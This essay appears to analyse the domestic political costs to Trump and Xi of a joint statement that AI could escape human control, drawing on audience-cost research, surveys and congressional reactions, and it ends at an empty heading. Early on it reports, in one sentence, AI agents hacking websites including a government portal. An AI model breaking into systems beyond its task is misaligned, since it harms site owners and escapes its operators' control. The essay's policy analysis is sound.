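# The domestic political costs of a joint US–China statement on catastrophic AI risk

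## Official statements that AI could escape control

Companies in the United States and China are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that carry out longer tasks with less supervision, and some of the people building them warn that humans could lose control of them. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of its developers or operators and they cannot stop or correct it. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, have asked Washington and Beijing to cooperate against this danger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*. They fear that AI systems could keep improving their own intelligence until nobody can control the process.

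Smaller incidents have made a loss of control easier to imagine. In 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI programs that complete tasks online) hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar cases, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. An agent that breaks into a website has misbehaved, but its operators have not fully lost control of it if they can still shut it down.

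An acknowledgment is an official statement that a risk is real, with or without a promise to act on it. A government can therefore acknowledge that AI could escape human control without planning to slow AI down, though people often hear the statement as the start of such a plan. In November 2026, for example, Donald Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that called for careful management, and then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The US and China have also set up a dialogue and a hotline for AI incidents, but as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out, these restrain neither country's development of AI and include no means of verification or enforcement.

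A government can acknowledge a danger more easily than it can commit to a limit. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) warned that separate statements by each government, even if made in parallel, would face problems with verifying and enforcing compliance. Those problems apply to promises, because a government that says only that a danger exists has made no commitment for an inspector to check.

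A president who wants to acknowledge the risk without accepting limits will find that harder at home than abroad. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that humanity could keep control of a vastly smarter machine. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Wang does not speak for any government, and the same admission from the White House would have given Ansari a much stronger argument.

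### One sentence in three forms

A government that decides to acknowledge the risk publicly must also decide who will issue the statement. The example statements below are invented, and they make as similar a claim about AI as their different forms allow.

| Form | Who issues it | Invented wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral acknowledgment | One government, in its own name | "The United States recognizes that advanced AI systems could come to act in ways people cannot stop." |
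| Parallel statements | Each government, in a separate text | Washington: "The two Presidents recognized that advanced AI systems could come to act in ways people cannot stop." Beijing: "The two heads of state agreed to guard against AI slipping out of human control." |
| Joint text | Both governments, in one agreed wording | "The United States and China recognize that advanced AI systems could come to act in ways people cannot stop." |

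If the US government states on its own that AI could escape control, it chooses all the wording. China may agree later, stay silent, or treat the admission as an American problem.

In parallel statements, each government also says that both leaders hold this view. But each writes for its own readers, so the two texts can differ. In the invented example, Washington describes a danger while Beijing describes a precaution, and either government could defend its version at home without defending the other's. Real texts differ in the same way. When the governments announced a new dialogue in September 2026, the White House called its subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council wrote "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

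Unlike separate statements, a joint statement commits both countries to the same wording, so neither government can soften it for a domestic audience. Officials also have to negotiate it word by word with a rival. In return, each government can point to the other's signature.

### What both governments signed at Bletchley

The nearest thing to a joint US–China text is the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed on 1 November 2023, at the AI safety summit the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park (UK Government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists both China and the United States.

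The signatories addressed control in mild terms. They wrote that substantial risks may arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. They added that these problems are hard to predict because developers don't fully understand the capabilities involved. In the strongest phrase in the document, they warned of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the models' most significant capabilities.

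China and the United States have come close to agreeing that loss of control could be catastrophic, but they have not said so explicitly. The sentence on catastrophe also covers deliberate harm, such as an attacker using a model to build a weapon, and the sentence on control does not mention catastrophe. A government could therefore deny having said that loss of control could be catastrophic without contradicting the text.

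The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration resolved to keep cooperating and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and they endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that could differ from country to country. They did not promise to limit development, but they placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of unusually powerful systems.

The Bletchley Declaration is weak evidence of how much political damage a joint US–China statement would do at home. An American president whose government signs with Britain, Japan, India and two dozen other countries can describe the result as a British initiative with wide support, and doesn't have to explain why he signed a statement with Xi Jinping alone.

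### Why the Geneva talks produced no shared view

Later that month President Joe Biden met Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco, and the two leaders agreed that their experts would meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House sent Tarun Chhabra, its senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology. The Chinese team included officials from the foreign ministry, four other state bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

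Four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times two years later that the Americans had arrived with high hopes and abruptly lost them. When the Americans raised runaway AI, the Chinese delegates treated the concern as academic and changed the subject to American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. A month after the meeting, China-US Focus also reported that the Chinese side had pressed for looser technology limits, and added that it had proposed joint research projects.

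American officials disagree about what lay behind this. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials regard any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". He also said they were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, a model that can do any intellectual task a person can), so talk of losing control of such a model struck them as "a bit abstract" and remote from the way AI was spreading through China's economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were either uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He thinks China trails because it lacks computing power, not because it has chosen a different path. The newspaper reports that in earlier negotiations Beijing pleaded that it was behind and came away with concessions, a pattern that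 would fit Remler's doubts.

The Chinese delegates' reason for not agreeing matters for any later text. If they sincerely found the risk remote, stronger models and worse incidents could change their minds. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that alarm over Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, revived talk in both capitals of an emergency channel in the spring of 2026. If they understood the risk and withheld agreement as a bargaining position, better evidence would have less effect, and China might accept a joint sentence only in exchange for a concession on chips. The published accounts can't settle which explanation is right, because the officials who spoke on the record are all American and no Chinese participant gives a version of events in them.

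The public summaries of the Geneva talks left out the American worry about runaway AI. The two governments issued no joint statement, and each told its own citizens that it had been firm with the other. The White House reported that it had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but did not mention loss of control. The Chinese foreign ministry reported its "stern stance" on American restrictions and said that both sides recognized that AI "also poses risks", according to Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*.

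### Xi at the White House

Xi raised the subject again on 24 September 2026, at the public arrival ceremony for his state visit to Washington. He called China and the United States leading nations in AI and said that they had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". He said they should ensure that its development "is always under human control and serves the well-being of the people". The quotations are from the official English version published by Xinhua, the state news agency (*Full text*, 2026).

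Xi's stated goal of keeping AI under control is a partial acknowledgment that it could escape, because the goal implies the danger. An American official told the *Los Angeles Times* that the remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. But Xi did not state the danger explicitly, and he also said that the two countries have the capability to manage AI.

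The wording also leaves room to deny that this is a warning about AI escaping control. In the Chinese original, as published in Yicai's *习近平在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞（全文）* (2026), what people must control is 人工智能发展, "AI development". A listener worried about rogue machines can take this as a warning about them, and an official in Beijing can take it as an instruction to keep firm control of the industry.

That summer, Xi had also said that AI should be "always under human control", and had called for more laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, Daily Sabah reports. The summer remark is better evidence of what he thinks, because calling for warning and emergency systems implies that he expects something could go wrong. In September, Xi said "we" on behalf of both countries while on the White House grounds, but the American president had not agreed to the statement.

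### The American statements

Trump, who had posted before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", mentioned AI only in passing in his own remarks. The United States had signed the Bletchley text under Biden, and under Trump it had moved away from that language. In 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on safe AI and replaced it with one aimed at American dominance. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes this change as a shift toward promoting innovation and removing regulation.

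Even so, Trump came closer to acknowledging the risk in the autumn of 2026 than his posts would suggest. Back from Shenzhen on 20 November, he told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi had therefore agreed on "some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. "Too super" is vague, but it attributes the problem to the power of the technology itself, whereas most American complaints about Chinese AI concern what the Chinese might do with it.

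Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the AI talks with Beijing, has been more careful. Earlier in November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Bessent's phrase is close to Xi's in substance. Both men said that humans should be in charge of AI, but neither said that AI might take control.

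US–China agreements about weapons do not state that AI could escape control, although headlines about "human control" can suggest that they do. The November 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, and the one on military operations that Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), concern decisions that people should not hand to a machine. A government can accept that rule and still believe that machines will always obey.

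### The missing joint text

As of 24 November 2026, news coverage showed no joint US–China text on loss of control. The Bletchley Declaration is multilateral and predates current American policy, while Xi's and Trump's remarks are unilateral. VOA notes that the November understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The "joint guardrails" had no published wording. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

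Domestic politics may not fully explain the lack of a joint statement. Geneva showed that the two governments could disagree about the risk itself, and a negotiator who suspects a trap will avoid signing one whatever voters think. But by late 2026 both leaders were saying publicly, though still separately, that AI needed watching. Part of the reason they had not said so together may be domestic. Congress is ready to see any agreement with China as weakness, and the Chinese public is used to hearing that American restrictions exist to hold China back. If the two leaders do state the danger, which form of statement would do each the least political damage at home, and why?

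## Audience costs and the other costs of a conciliatory statement

Political scientists who study how leaders' foreign policy statements can hurt them at home usually start with the theory of audience costs. An audience cost is the domestic penalty a leader suffers for making a public commitment and then breaking it. James Fearon developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why governments sometimes believe each other's military threats. An official warning that AI could escape human control makes no threat, so Fearon's theory covers only part of what Trump or Xi would risk by issuing one.

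### Why a penalty makes a threat believable

Governments in a dispute have good reason to exaggerate how willing they are to fight. If bluffing carries no penalty, a leader who would never go to war can make the same threat as one who would, and the opponent can't tell which kind of leader it faces. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) argued that citizens who punish bluffing can solve this problem.

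His argument begins with a leader who makes a threat that people at home can hear. If the opponent ignores it, the leader has to fight or back down. If he backs down, citizens think their country has lost credibility, face or honor, and they can respond by lowering their approval of him, opposing his other policies or removing him from office. Because both sides can foresee this, the leader has more reason to fight than he had before he made the threat, and the opponent has more reason to take him seriously.

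In a hypothetical example, two presidents each want an invading army to leave a neighboring country, and each values its withdrawal at 10 points. War would subtract 5 points for President A and 20 for President B. If they say nothing, both stay at zero.

If citizens don't punish bluffing, a president loses nothing by backing down, and both presidents would rather back down than fight. Both can threaten freely, so the invader has no reason to take either threat seriously. Now suppose citizens take 8 points from any president who threatens and then backs down.

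| | Cost of fighting | Cost of backing down after a public threat | What the president does if the invader stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| President A | 5 | 8 | Fights |
| President B | 20 | 8 | Backs down |

President A would now carry out a threat. President B would still be bluffing, but bluffing has become risky. If p is the chance that the invader leaves when threatened, President A's expected payoff from making a threat is 10p − 5(1 − p), which is above zero when p is more than one third. President B's is 10p − 8(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is more than four ninths, or about 44 percent. If both presidents put the chance at 40 percent, only A makes a threat, so an invader who hears one can conclude that it comes from a president who will fight.

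In Fearon's own model, each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. If the penalty in the example rose above 20 points, even President B would fight. A leader who intends to give in therefore does better to give in early, and one who stays in the confrontation gives the other side evidence that he is serious.

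Fearon concluded from this that once a crisis has begun, the two sides' relative military strength and interests have no direct effect on who backs down. The side whose audience would punish a retreat more is less likely to retreat. He expected audiences in democracies to punish retreat more, which would let democracies signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states can, though later researchers have argued that many autocrats face audience costs too.

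Voters can also punish a leader for going to war, and a threat loses force if they would punish war more than a retreat. If voters took another 4 points from President A for fighting, A would lose 9 points in total by going to war and would back down after all. Trager and Vavreck (2011) made this argument in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* and ran two large survey experiments to measure a president's approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. Showing that a threat is believable therefore requires comparing the penalties for retreat and war, not just evidence that citizens dislike bluffing.

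### How large the penalty is in surveys

Audience costs are hard to study in history because a leader who expects a heavy penalty for bluffing will avoid bluffing. The heaviest penalties should therefore rarely occur.

Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford University, got around this by using hypothetical crises. For *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), he ran public opinion surveys that randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a short story about a country invading its neighbor. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops if the attack continued, but sent none when it did. Both groups then rated how the president had handled the situation.

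Tomz measured the audience cost by subtraction:

audience cost = approval of a president who stays out − approval of a president who threatens and then backs down

Tomz's basic comparison produced a gap of 16 percentage points, according to *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which later repeated the comparison. The United States stays out of the fighting in both stories, so the gap cannot come from respondents' views on whether it should have fought. Tomz also varied the invader's political system, motive and power, the American interests at stake, and how far the president had escalated before giving up. He found audience costs across a wide range of these conditions, and larger ones after more escalation. Of the respondents who disapproved, 72 percent objected that the president had said one thing and done another. Most of these objectors worried about the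 country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority mentioned honesty for its own sake.

A president who threatens war and then backs down may lose approval both for making the threat and for failing to carry it out. Tomz's subtraction combines these two losses, which Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated in *Decomposing Audience Costs*. The inconsistency cost is the approval a leader loses for contradicting his earlier words, and the belligerence cost is the approval he loses for having threatened force. Suppose a president loses 6 points of approval when he threatens war and another 10 when he fails to follow through. Tomz's method would report a penalty of 16, but keeping his word would have avoided only 10 of those points. Kertzer and Brutger concluded from their own survey experiment that earlier experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance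 between the two costs depends on which voters a leader relies on.

The belligerence cost is directly relevant to a statement about AI because voters impose it on a leader for what he says, before he has broken any promise. Kertzer and Brutger studied people who dislike talk of war, not conciliatory talk, but if voters can punish a president for threatening a rival, they could presumably also punish him for agreeing with one.

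Researchers also disagree about why anyone punishes inconsistency. Ashworth and Ramsay (2024), in *The Accountability of Politicians in International Crises*, built a mathematical model of citizens who care only about results, not consistency. Even these citizens do best by punishing a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down. Whether they should also punish him for backing down when the alternative is war depends on how bad the war would be and what would happen without one. A drop in approval after a broken threat is therefore weak evidence that voters value consistency in itself.

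Other researchers think voters mainly punish apparent incompetence. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions the evidence that voters punish leaders to defend the nation's honor, and criticizes the stories used in earlier surveys for mixing different explanations. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, applies the competence explanation to Trump's threats against North Korea. Large majorities of Americans wanted no conflict with a nuclear-armed country, so backing away from one would hardly have made Trump look incompetent to them. If this is right, a leader loses little support by switching to a policy people already wanted. A president who moved from dismissing the dangers of AI to warning about them might lose less support than his critics would hope, provided voters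 were already worried.

### The search for audience costs in real crises

In 2011 Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard reported that they had looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. A year later the historian Marc Trachtenberg reported much the same after studying about a dozen crises between great powers.

Snyder and Borghard gave several reasons for the absence of audience costs. Leaders consider it imprudent to make a threat that clearly commits them, so they leave themselves room to retreat. Citizens care more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said before. They also care about national honor and resolve whether or not anybody has made an explicit threat, so a leader can look weak without breaking his word. Authoritarian governments that face democratic threats do not reason about the democratic leader's voters in the way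 the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard did find audience costs playing a secondary part in a few cases, but there the public had been hawkish before the leader threatened anyone.

Defenders of the theory reply that if leaders foresee the penalty and avoid it, historians will find few examples of leaders incurring it. Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco tried to measure the penalty anyway in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (American Journal of Political Science, 2018). They built a model of repeated crises in which leaders anticipate audience costs, then estimated those costs for 125 countries by working out which values best accounted for how often countries actually started disputes, stood firm, escalated or backed down. They also found that rivalry lowers the audience costs of democracies, so survey results about an unnamed invader may not apply to American dealings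 with China.

This reply answers one of Snyder and Borghard's points well. If leaders avoid clear threats for fear of being trapped by them, as Snyder and Borghard observed, that fear is evidence that audience costs are real. But the reply doesn't address their claim that citizens judge the substance of a policy first. The estimates for 125 countries also depend on the model, since nobody observed the costs directly.

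The skeptics' findings imply more political risk for a leader who wants to warn about AI than the theory they criticize does. In Fearon's account, the audience does not punish a leader who keeps his commitments. If Snyder and Borghard are right, citizens can punish him for the content of a statement, or because it offends their sense of national honor, even if he keeps every commitment in it.

### A warning is not a threat

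A president who signs a statement that "advanced AI systems could come to act in ways people cannot stop" makes no demand and promises no action, so no later event could show that the president failed to carry it out. By contrast, "If your army does not withdraw, we will send troops" contains a demand and a promised action, and everyone can check later whether the army withdrew and whether the troops went.

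The standard theory therefore gives no direct reason to expect a penalty on the day a government acknowledges the risk. Any penalty that day must come from something else.

Audience costs could still appear later if the governments added a promise. Bearce and Cook (2015) point out that scholars have extended Fearon's argument beyond military crises to many kinds of international commitment, though they describe the experimental results as somewhat mixed. Snyder and Borghard had questioned whether audiences in crises care about consistency or about the policy itself, and in *Promises or Policies?* Chaudoin (2012) raised the same doubt about international agreements. If a US–China text committed both governments to test powerful models before release, a president who later dropped the tests would have broken a public commitment, and Fearon's logic would apply to him much as it applies to a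 leader who bluffs.

An audience cost needs a commitment that people can recognize as broken, and diplomats can usually write a text without one. Many official texts fall between a bare warning and a clear promise. The Bletchley signatories resolved to act "as appropriate", and an opponent would struggle to show when any of them had failed to do so. Trump's "joint guardrails" are unpublished, so nobody could tell whether he had abandoned them. A president who warned of a catastrophe and then did nothing would look odd, and a critic could claim that the warning implied a duty to act, but the president could answer that he had only described a risk.

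### Four costs of one statement

A leader who acknowledges the risk of losing control of AI could be harmed politically at home in four ways. In the table, "concession cost" and "association cost" are working labels, and the other two terms come from the research on threats.

| Cost | What people at home punish | When the leader can start paying it |
|---|---|---|
| Concession cost | Seeming to give the rival something | As soon as the statement is public |
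| Association cost | Signing a text with the rival | As soon as the rival's name is on it |
| Inconsistency cost | Contradicting the leader's own earlier words | As soon as the statement is public |
| Audience cost | Breaking a commitment in the statement | Only after a breach |

Only the penalty for a later breach is an audience cost in Fearon's sense.

The concession cost comes from what people think the statement gives away. An American critic might hear a warning about loss of control as an argument for slowing American companies down while Chinese ones catch up. A Chinese critic might hear it as agreement with a story Washington tells to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Both can object before any promise is broken, and neither cares much whether the warning is true. The cost can also arise when a government speaks alone, since a rival can benefit from an admission without having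 done anything to obtain it.

A leader incurs the association cost because of who the partner is. Suppose that on Monday the White House publishes, in its own name, the sentence about AI systems that people cannot stop, and on Friday it publishes the same sentence jointly with China. The claim about AI has not changed, so any extra anger on Friday is about the partner or about a suspected concession to it. In practice, these two reactions are hard to separate. Someone who distrusts Beijing may assume that Chinese officials signed only because the text helps them, and then treat their signature as evidence of a concession.

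The inconsistency cost depends on the leader's record, so signing the same text would carry a higher one for Trump than for Xi. A solemn warning from Trump would invite critics to quote his post about leaving AI "exactly where it is", although his "too super" remark in November made a later warning less of a reversal. Xi had already called for human control of AI, so he could present stronger wording as the next step in the same policy.

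"Inconsistency" has a slightly different meaning here than in Kertzer and Brutger's work. They studied a leader whose actions contradict his words, and the penalty for that is part of an audience cost. A president who acknowledges a danger he used to dismiss contradicts his earlier words with new ones. He has changed his mind rather than broken a commitment, though people may dislike both for the same reason.

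Distinguishing these costs matters because a change that lowers one can leave another untouched. Removing every promise from a text protects a leader from later being accused of breaking one, but it doesn't reduce the concession cost or the association cost. Vague wording could even raise the concession cost, because critics can read the worst meaning into it. A clear promise from both sides makes a later breach easier to prove, but it also gives the leader an answer when critics ask what the rival gave in return.

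Opinion polls alone would not separate these costs. A poll taken the week after signing would combine the concession, association and inconsistency costs, and could not include an audience cost because nobody would have broken a commitment yet. It would also include any approval the leader gained from people who fear AI and welcomed the warning, so a president could incur the first three costs and still gain support overall.

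### Promises to stay out of a war

Nearly all the early experiments on inconsistency involved a president who threatened to fight and then did not. If people dislike inconsistency itself, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then enters it. Abraham Lincoln said in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, and within months he authorized one. Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and then asked Congress to declare war on Germany.

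Levy and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2014 with 2,226 respondents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They followed Tomz's story of an invasion as closely as they could. In the four basic versions, the president either threatened to send troops or said that the United States would stay out, and then either sent troops or did not. In two further versions, the president reversed course after receiving new information that doing so was in the American interest, and military experts agreed.

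| What the president said | What he did | Approval | Approval when he cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| Threatened to fight | Backed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened to fight | Went in | 53% | – |
| Would stay out | "Backed in" | 41% | 51% |

Levy and colleagues measured the penalty for inconsistency by comparing presidents who made the same final decision. A president who stayed out of the war did 22 points worse if he had first threatened to fight, and one who fought did 12 points worse if he had first promised to stay out. The 22-point penalty is larger than Tomz's 16, but his figure is within its margin of error.

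The 12-point penalty is the more useful number for a statement about AI. It is evidence that people punish inconsistency even when the leader threatened nobody, which supports the idea that a leader can incur an inconsistency cost outside a standoff. A promise to stay out of a war also resembles a promise that a US–China statement might one day contain, not to build or release something. A president who broke such a promise would be "backing in" to the activity he had renounced.

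Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why respondents were gentler on a president who broke a promise to stay out. The threat in their story named the event that would trigger it, so respondents could easily see that the president had not followed through. The promise to stay out had no such conditions, and people may have heard it as a promise to stay out for now. Respondents were also 8 points more likely to assume that a president who entered the war had learned something new, even when the story mentioned no new information. Diplomats who want to limit a later audience cost could leave dates and triggers out of an undertaking, which would give citizens less to hold the leader to.

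Respondents who read about a president entering a war he had promised to avoid were only 8 points more likely to call him incompetent, compared with more than 30 points for one who backed out of a threat. But in both cases, the share who thought other countries would doubt his future threats and promises rose by more than 30 points. An American president who broke an agreement on AI might therefore keep his reputation for competence but still leave his own citizens thinking that other countries would trust US promises less.

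New information changed the results a great deal. A president who cited it when he backed out of a threat won 65 percent approval, 14 points more than one who had stayed out from the start. A president who cited it when he entered a war he had promised to stay out of did about as well as one who had threatened to fight all along. In a follow-up survey, new intelligence helped slightly more than expert agreement, though each helped on its own.

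A leader who wants to change his position on AI can therefore defend himself against the inconsistency cost by citing new information. Trump could say that the attacks on websites by OpenAI's agents in 2026 taught him something he had not known when he asked for AI to be left alone. This defense would also weaken any promise he made, because he could cite new intelligence about China to justify breaking it.

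The survey probably makes that defense look stronger than it would be in Washington, mainly because the researchers presented the new information to respondents as a fact. A president has to persuade people that he has learned something new, while his opponents say that he gave in to Beijing. Military experts in the survey also agreed with the president's decision, whereas AI researchers disagree in public about whether machines could escape human control, and a hostile senator could easily find one to testify that nothing had changed. The sample is a smaller concern. It was younger, more male and better educated than the American public, with 86 percent under 44 compared with 44 percent of adults nationally, but Levy and colleagues found similar results when they looked at separate groups such as men and women.

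## The charge of appeasement in Congress

Members of Congress who think a president has conceded too much to China often accuse him of appeasement, meaning that he made concessions in the hope of satisfying a hostile state. They usually add that the concessions will invite further demands. Republicans accused Biden of this in 2023, and Democrats made a similar charge against Trump in 2026. Neither president had signed a statement with Xi that AI could escape human control, so these accusations are indirect evidence of the political damage such a statement would do.

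### Republicans on Biden and Xi in 2023

At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to start AI talks, reopen military communications and work together against fentanyl. Republicans had begun attacking the summit before it started. In *Wicker, Risch, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2023), 22 Republican senators called it astounding that Biden would meet Xi without first securing Chinese commitments on fentanyl and the release of detained Americans. They also warned him not to "give an inch" on Taiwan.

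On the day of the summit, Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri said that Biden's "empty engagement, appeasement, and doling out concessions" had emboldened China (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, *Senator Schmitt Statement on Joe Biden's Meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2023). A day later Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained of meetings held "without getting anything in return" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul on President Biden's Disappointing Meeting with Chairman Xi*, 2023). As an example of a concession, he cited the removal of a Chinese organization from the entity list, which names foreign bodies that American firms need a license to supply.

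Senator Jim Risch of Idaho, then the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that Biden was "caving to Xi in exchange for a series of meaningless working groups". The committee's *Risch on Biden-Xi Meeting* is undated, and the remark could also be about the two leaders' 2022 meeting in Bali. Risch did sign the joint statement before the Woodside summit, so he clearly opposed that summit.

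None of these four statements mentions AI. The senators and McCaul attacked the summit as a whole, and the new AI talks were at most one of the "working groups" and further meetings they dismissed. Such critics are unlikely to count it as a gain if a president brings home only an agreement to talk.

### The argument, premise by premise

The critics' complaints combine into an argument with four premises:

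1. By making the statement, the United States gives China something of value.
2. China gives nothing of equal worth in return.
3. China will not keep its word.
4. Talks with China restrain American policy.

The critics had trade, Taiwan and detainees in mind. The premises do less well against a bare, one-sentence acknowledgment of risk.

**The statement gives China something of value.** The most valuable thing it could give China is a slower American competitor, since one sentence transfers no chips, money or technical knowledge. A president's admission of catastrophic risk could strengthen calls for a pause like Ansari's, and American companies might end up under rules that their Chinese competitors do not face. In September 2026, Trump himself called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing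 bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

Supporters of a pause can already quote warnings, including some from the heads of AI companies, and Congress would still have to pass the rules. A president's statement would strengthen their case somewhat, because he can sign or veto the bill. The premise is therefore weak, though not baseless, if the joint statement only acknowledges the risk.

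Some critics charge that China gives nothing of equal worth in return. That is true if the United States acknowledges the risk alone, but in a joint statement China makes the same admission in the same words. A critic who calls China's admission worthless has to explain why the same admission is worth so much when the United States makes it.

The best argument for the charge of appeasement is that American legislators and journalists can press a president over what he has signed, while Chinese citizens have far fewer ways to press Xi. Xi has also already called for human control of AI, so he would give up less by signing. But these differences are a better reason to ask China for more, such as prompt reporting of AI incidents, than to refuse to sign.

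**China will not keep its word.** Schmitt's office recalled that Xi assured President Barack Obama he would not militarize the South China Sea, then told his commanders to strengthen China's presence there. A statement that only acknowledges the risk contains no promise for China to break. Chinese officials could sign it without believing it, but that would hurt the United States only if Washington relied on their sincerity, for example by slowing its own companies because it expected China to do the same.

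Both parties also distrust Chinese promises, and that distrust would become much more dangerous to a president if the text included a commitment. Including one would invite Schmitt's complaint about broken promises, but leaving commitments out would not answer McCaul's complaint about getting nothing in return.

Risch argued that engagement had constrained American policy in the Pacific, and that the Biden administration had slowed assistance to Taiwan "in an effort to appease China". An administration that wants the next meeting to go ahead has a reason to postpone anything that would anger Beijing, such as an arms sale or a new chip restriction. This criticism applies more to the negotiations than to the joint statement itself, because the restraint may begin months before anybody signs. A president who acknowledged the risk without China would need no meeting, and so would not have this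 reason to hold back. Approving an arms sale to Taiwan in the same month as the joint statement would be a good answer to the criticism, although China might then refuse to sign.

| Premise | Unilateral acknowledgment | Joint text without promises |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gives something of value | Weak: an argument for slowing American firms | Equally weak, but China makes the same admission |
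| China gives nothing of equal worth | True | Doubtful: the words match, but their effects may differ |
| China will not keep its word | Does not apply | Does not apply until somebody adds a promise |
| Talks restrain American policy | Does not apply | Plausible, because officials have to negotiate the text |

A joint statement therefore addresses the complaint about reciprocity but makes the complaint about restraint more likely. Critics can also combine the last premise with the first by claiming that the United States delayed an arms sale or relaxed a chip rule in exchange for the statement.

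### Democrats on Trump and Xi in 2026

By 2026 the parties had switched roles, with Republicans now in the White House. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Treasury Secretary Bessent then announced that the two governments would discuss AI. He said the talks would seek "best practices" for keeping powerful models from nonstate actors, such as terrorists or criminals, which is a less contentious aim than preventing loss of control.

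Semafor asked senators about the plan and found disagreement within the Democratic Party. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported it and wanted "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was "not opposed" but wanted to know the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. Three senators are too few to show where Congress stood, but Blumenthal's answer shows that a politician can object to AI talks before the president has conceded anything.

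Democrats were much harsher when Xi came to Washington in September, though mainly about chips and trade. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The administration had loosened some export controls and in May licensed sales of Nvidia's older H200 chips to China. Elizabeth Warren objected that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, might help negotiate the controls away. The practical size of this concession is disputed. Nvidia said the licenses had attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter. A White House spokesman replied that Biden had let critical technology flow overseas and that Trump had the strictest export controls in modern history.

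Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, accused Trump of "giving away the store to China" while Beijing broke its trade promises, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). He was complaining about farm purchases and rare earths, which American manufacturers need. At least 19 Senate Democrats also signed a statement criticizing the chip sales and calling on Trump to deliver $1.3 billion in funds and a $14 billion arms package to Taiwan. The Straits Times' *US Democrats criticise lavish Trump-Xi summit as lacking substance* reported that some Republicans also called on him to deliver the funds.

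John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, answered Schumer by saying that Trump practiced "peace through strength". He argued that weakness invites aggression and strength deters it, and cited Trump's measures on energy, minerals and Greenland as evidence of strength. IANS noted that Barrasso did not discuss Schumer's chip bills individually. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised the summit's constructive tone and called the relationship "too big to fail", but insisted that the United States keep its lead in AI.

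### Two letters asking for AI talks

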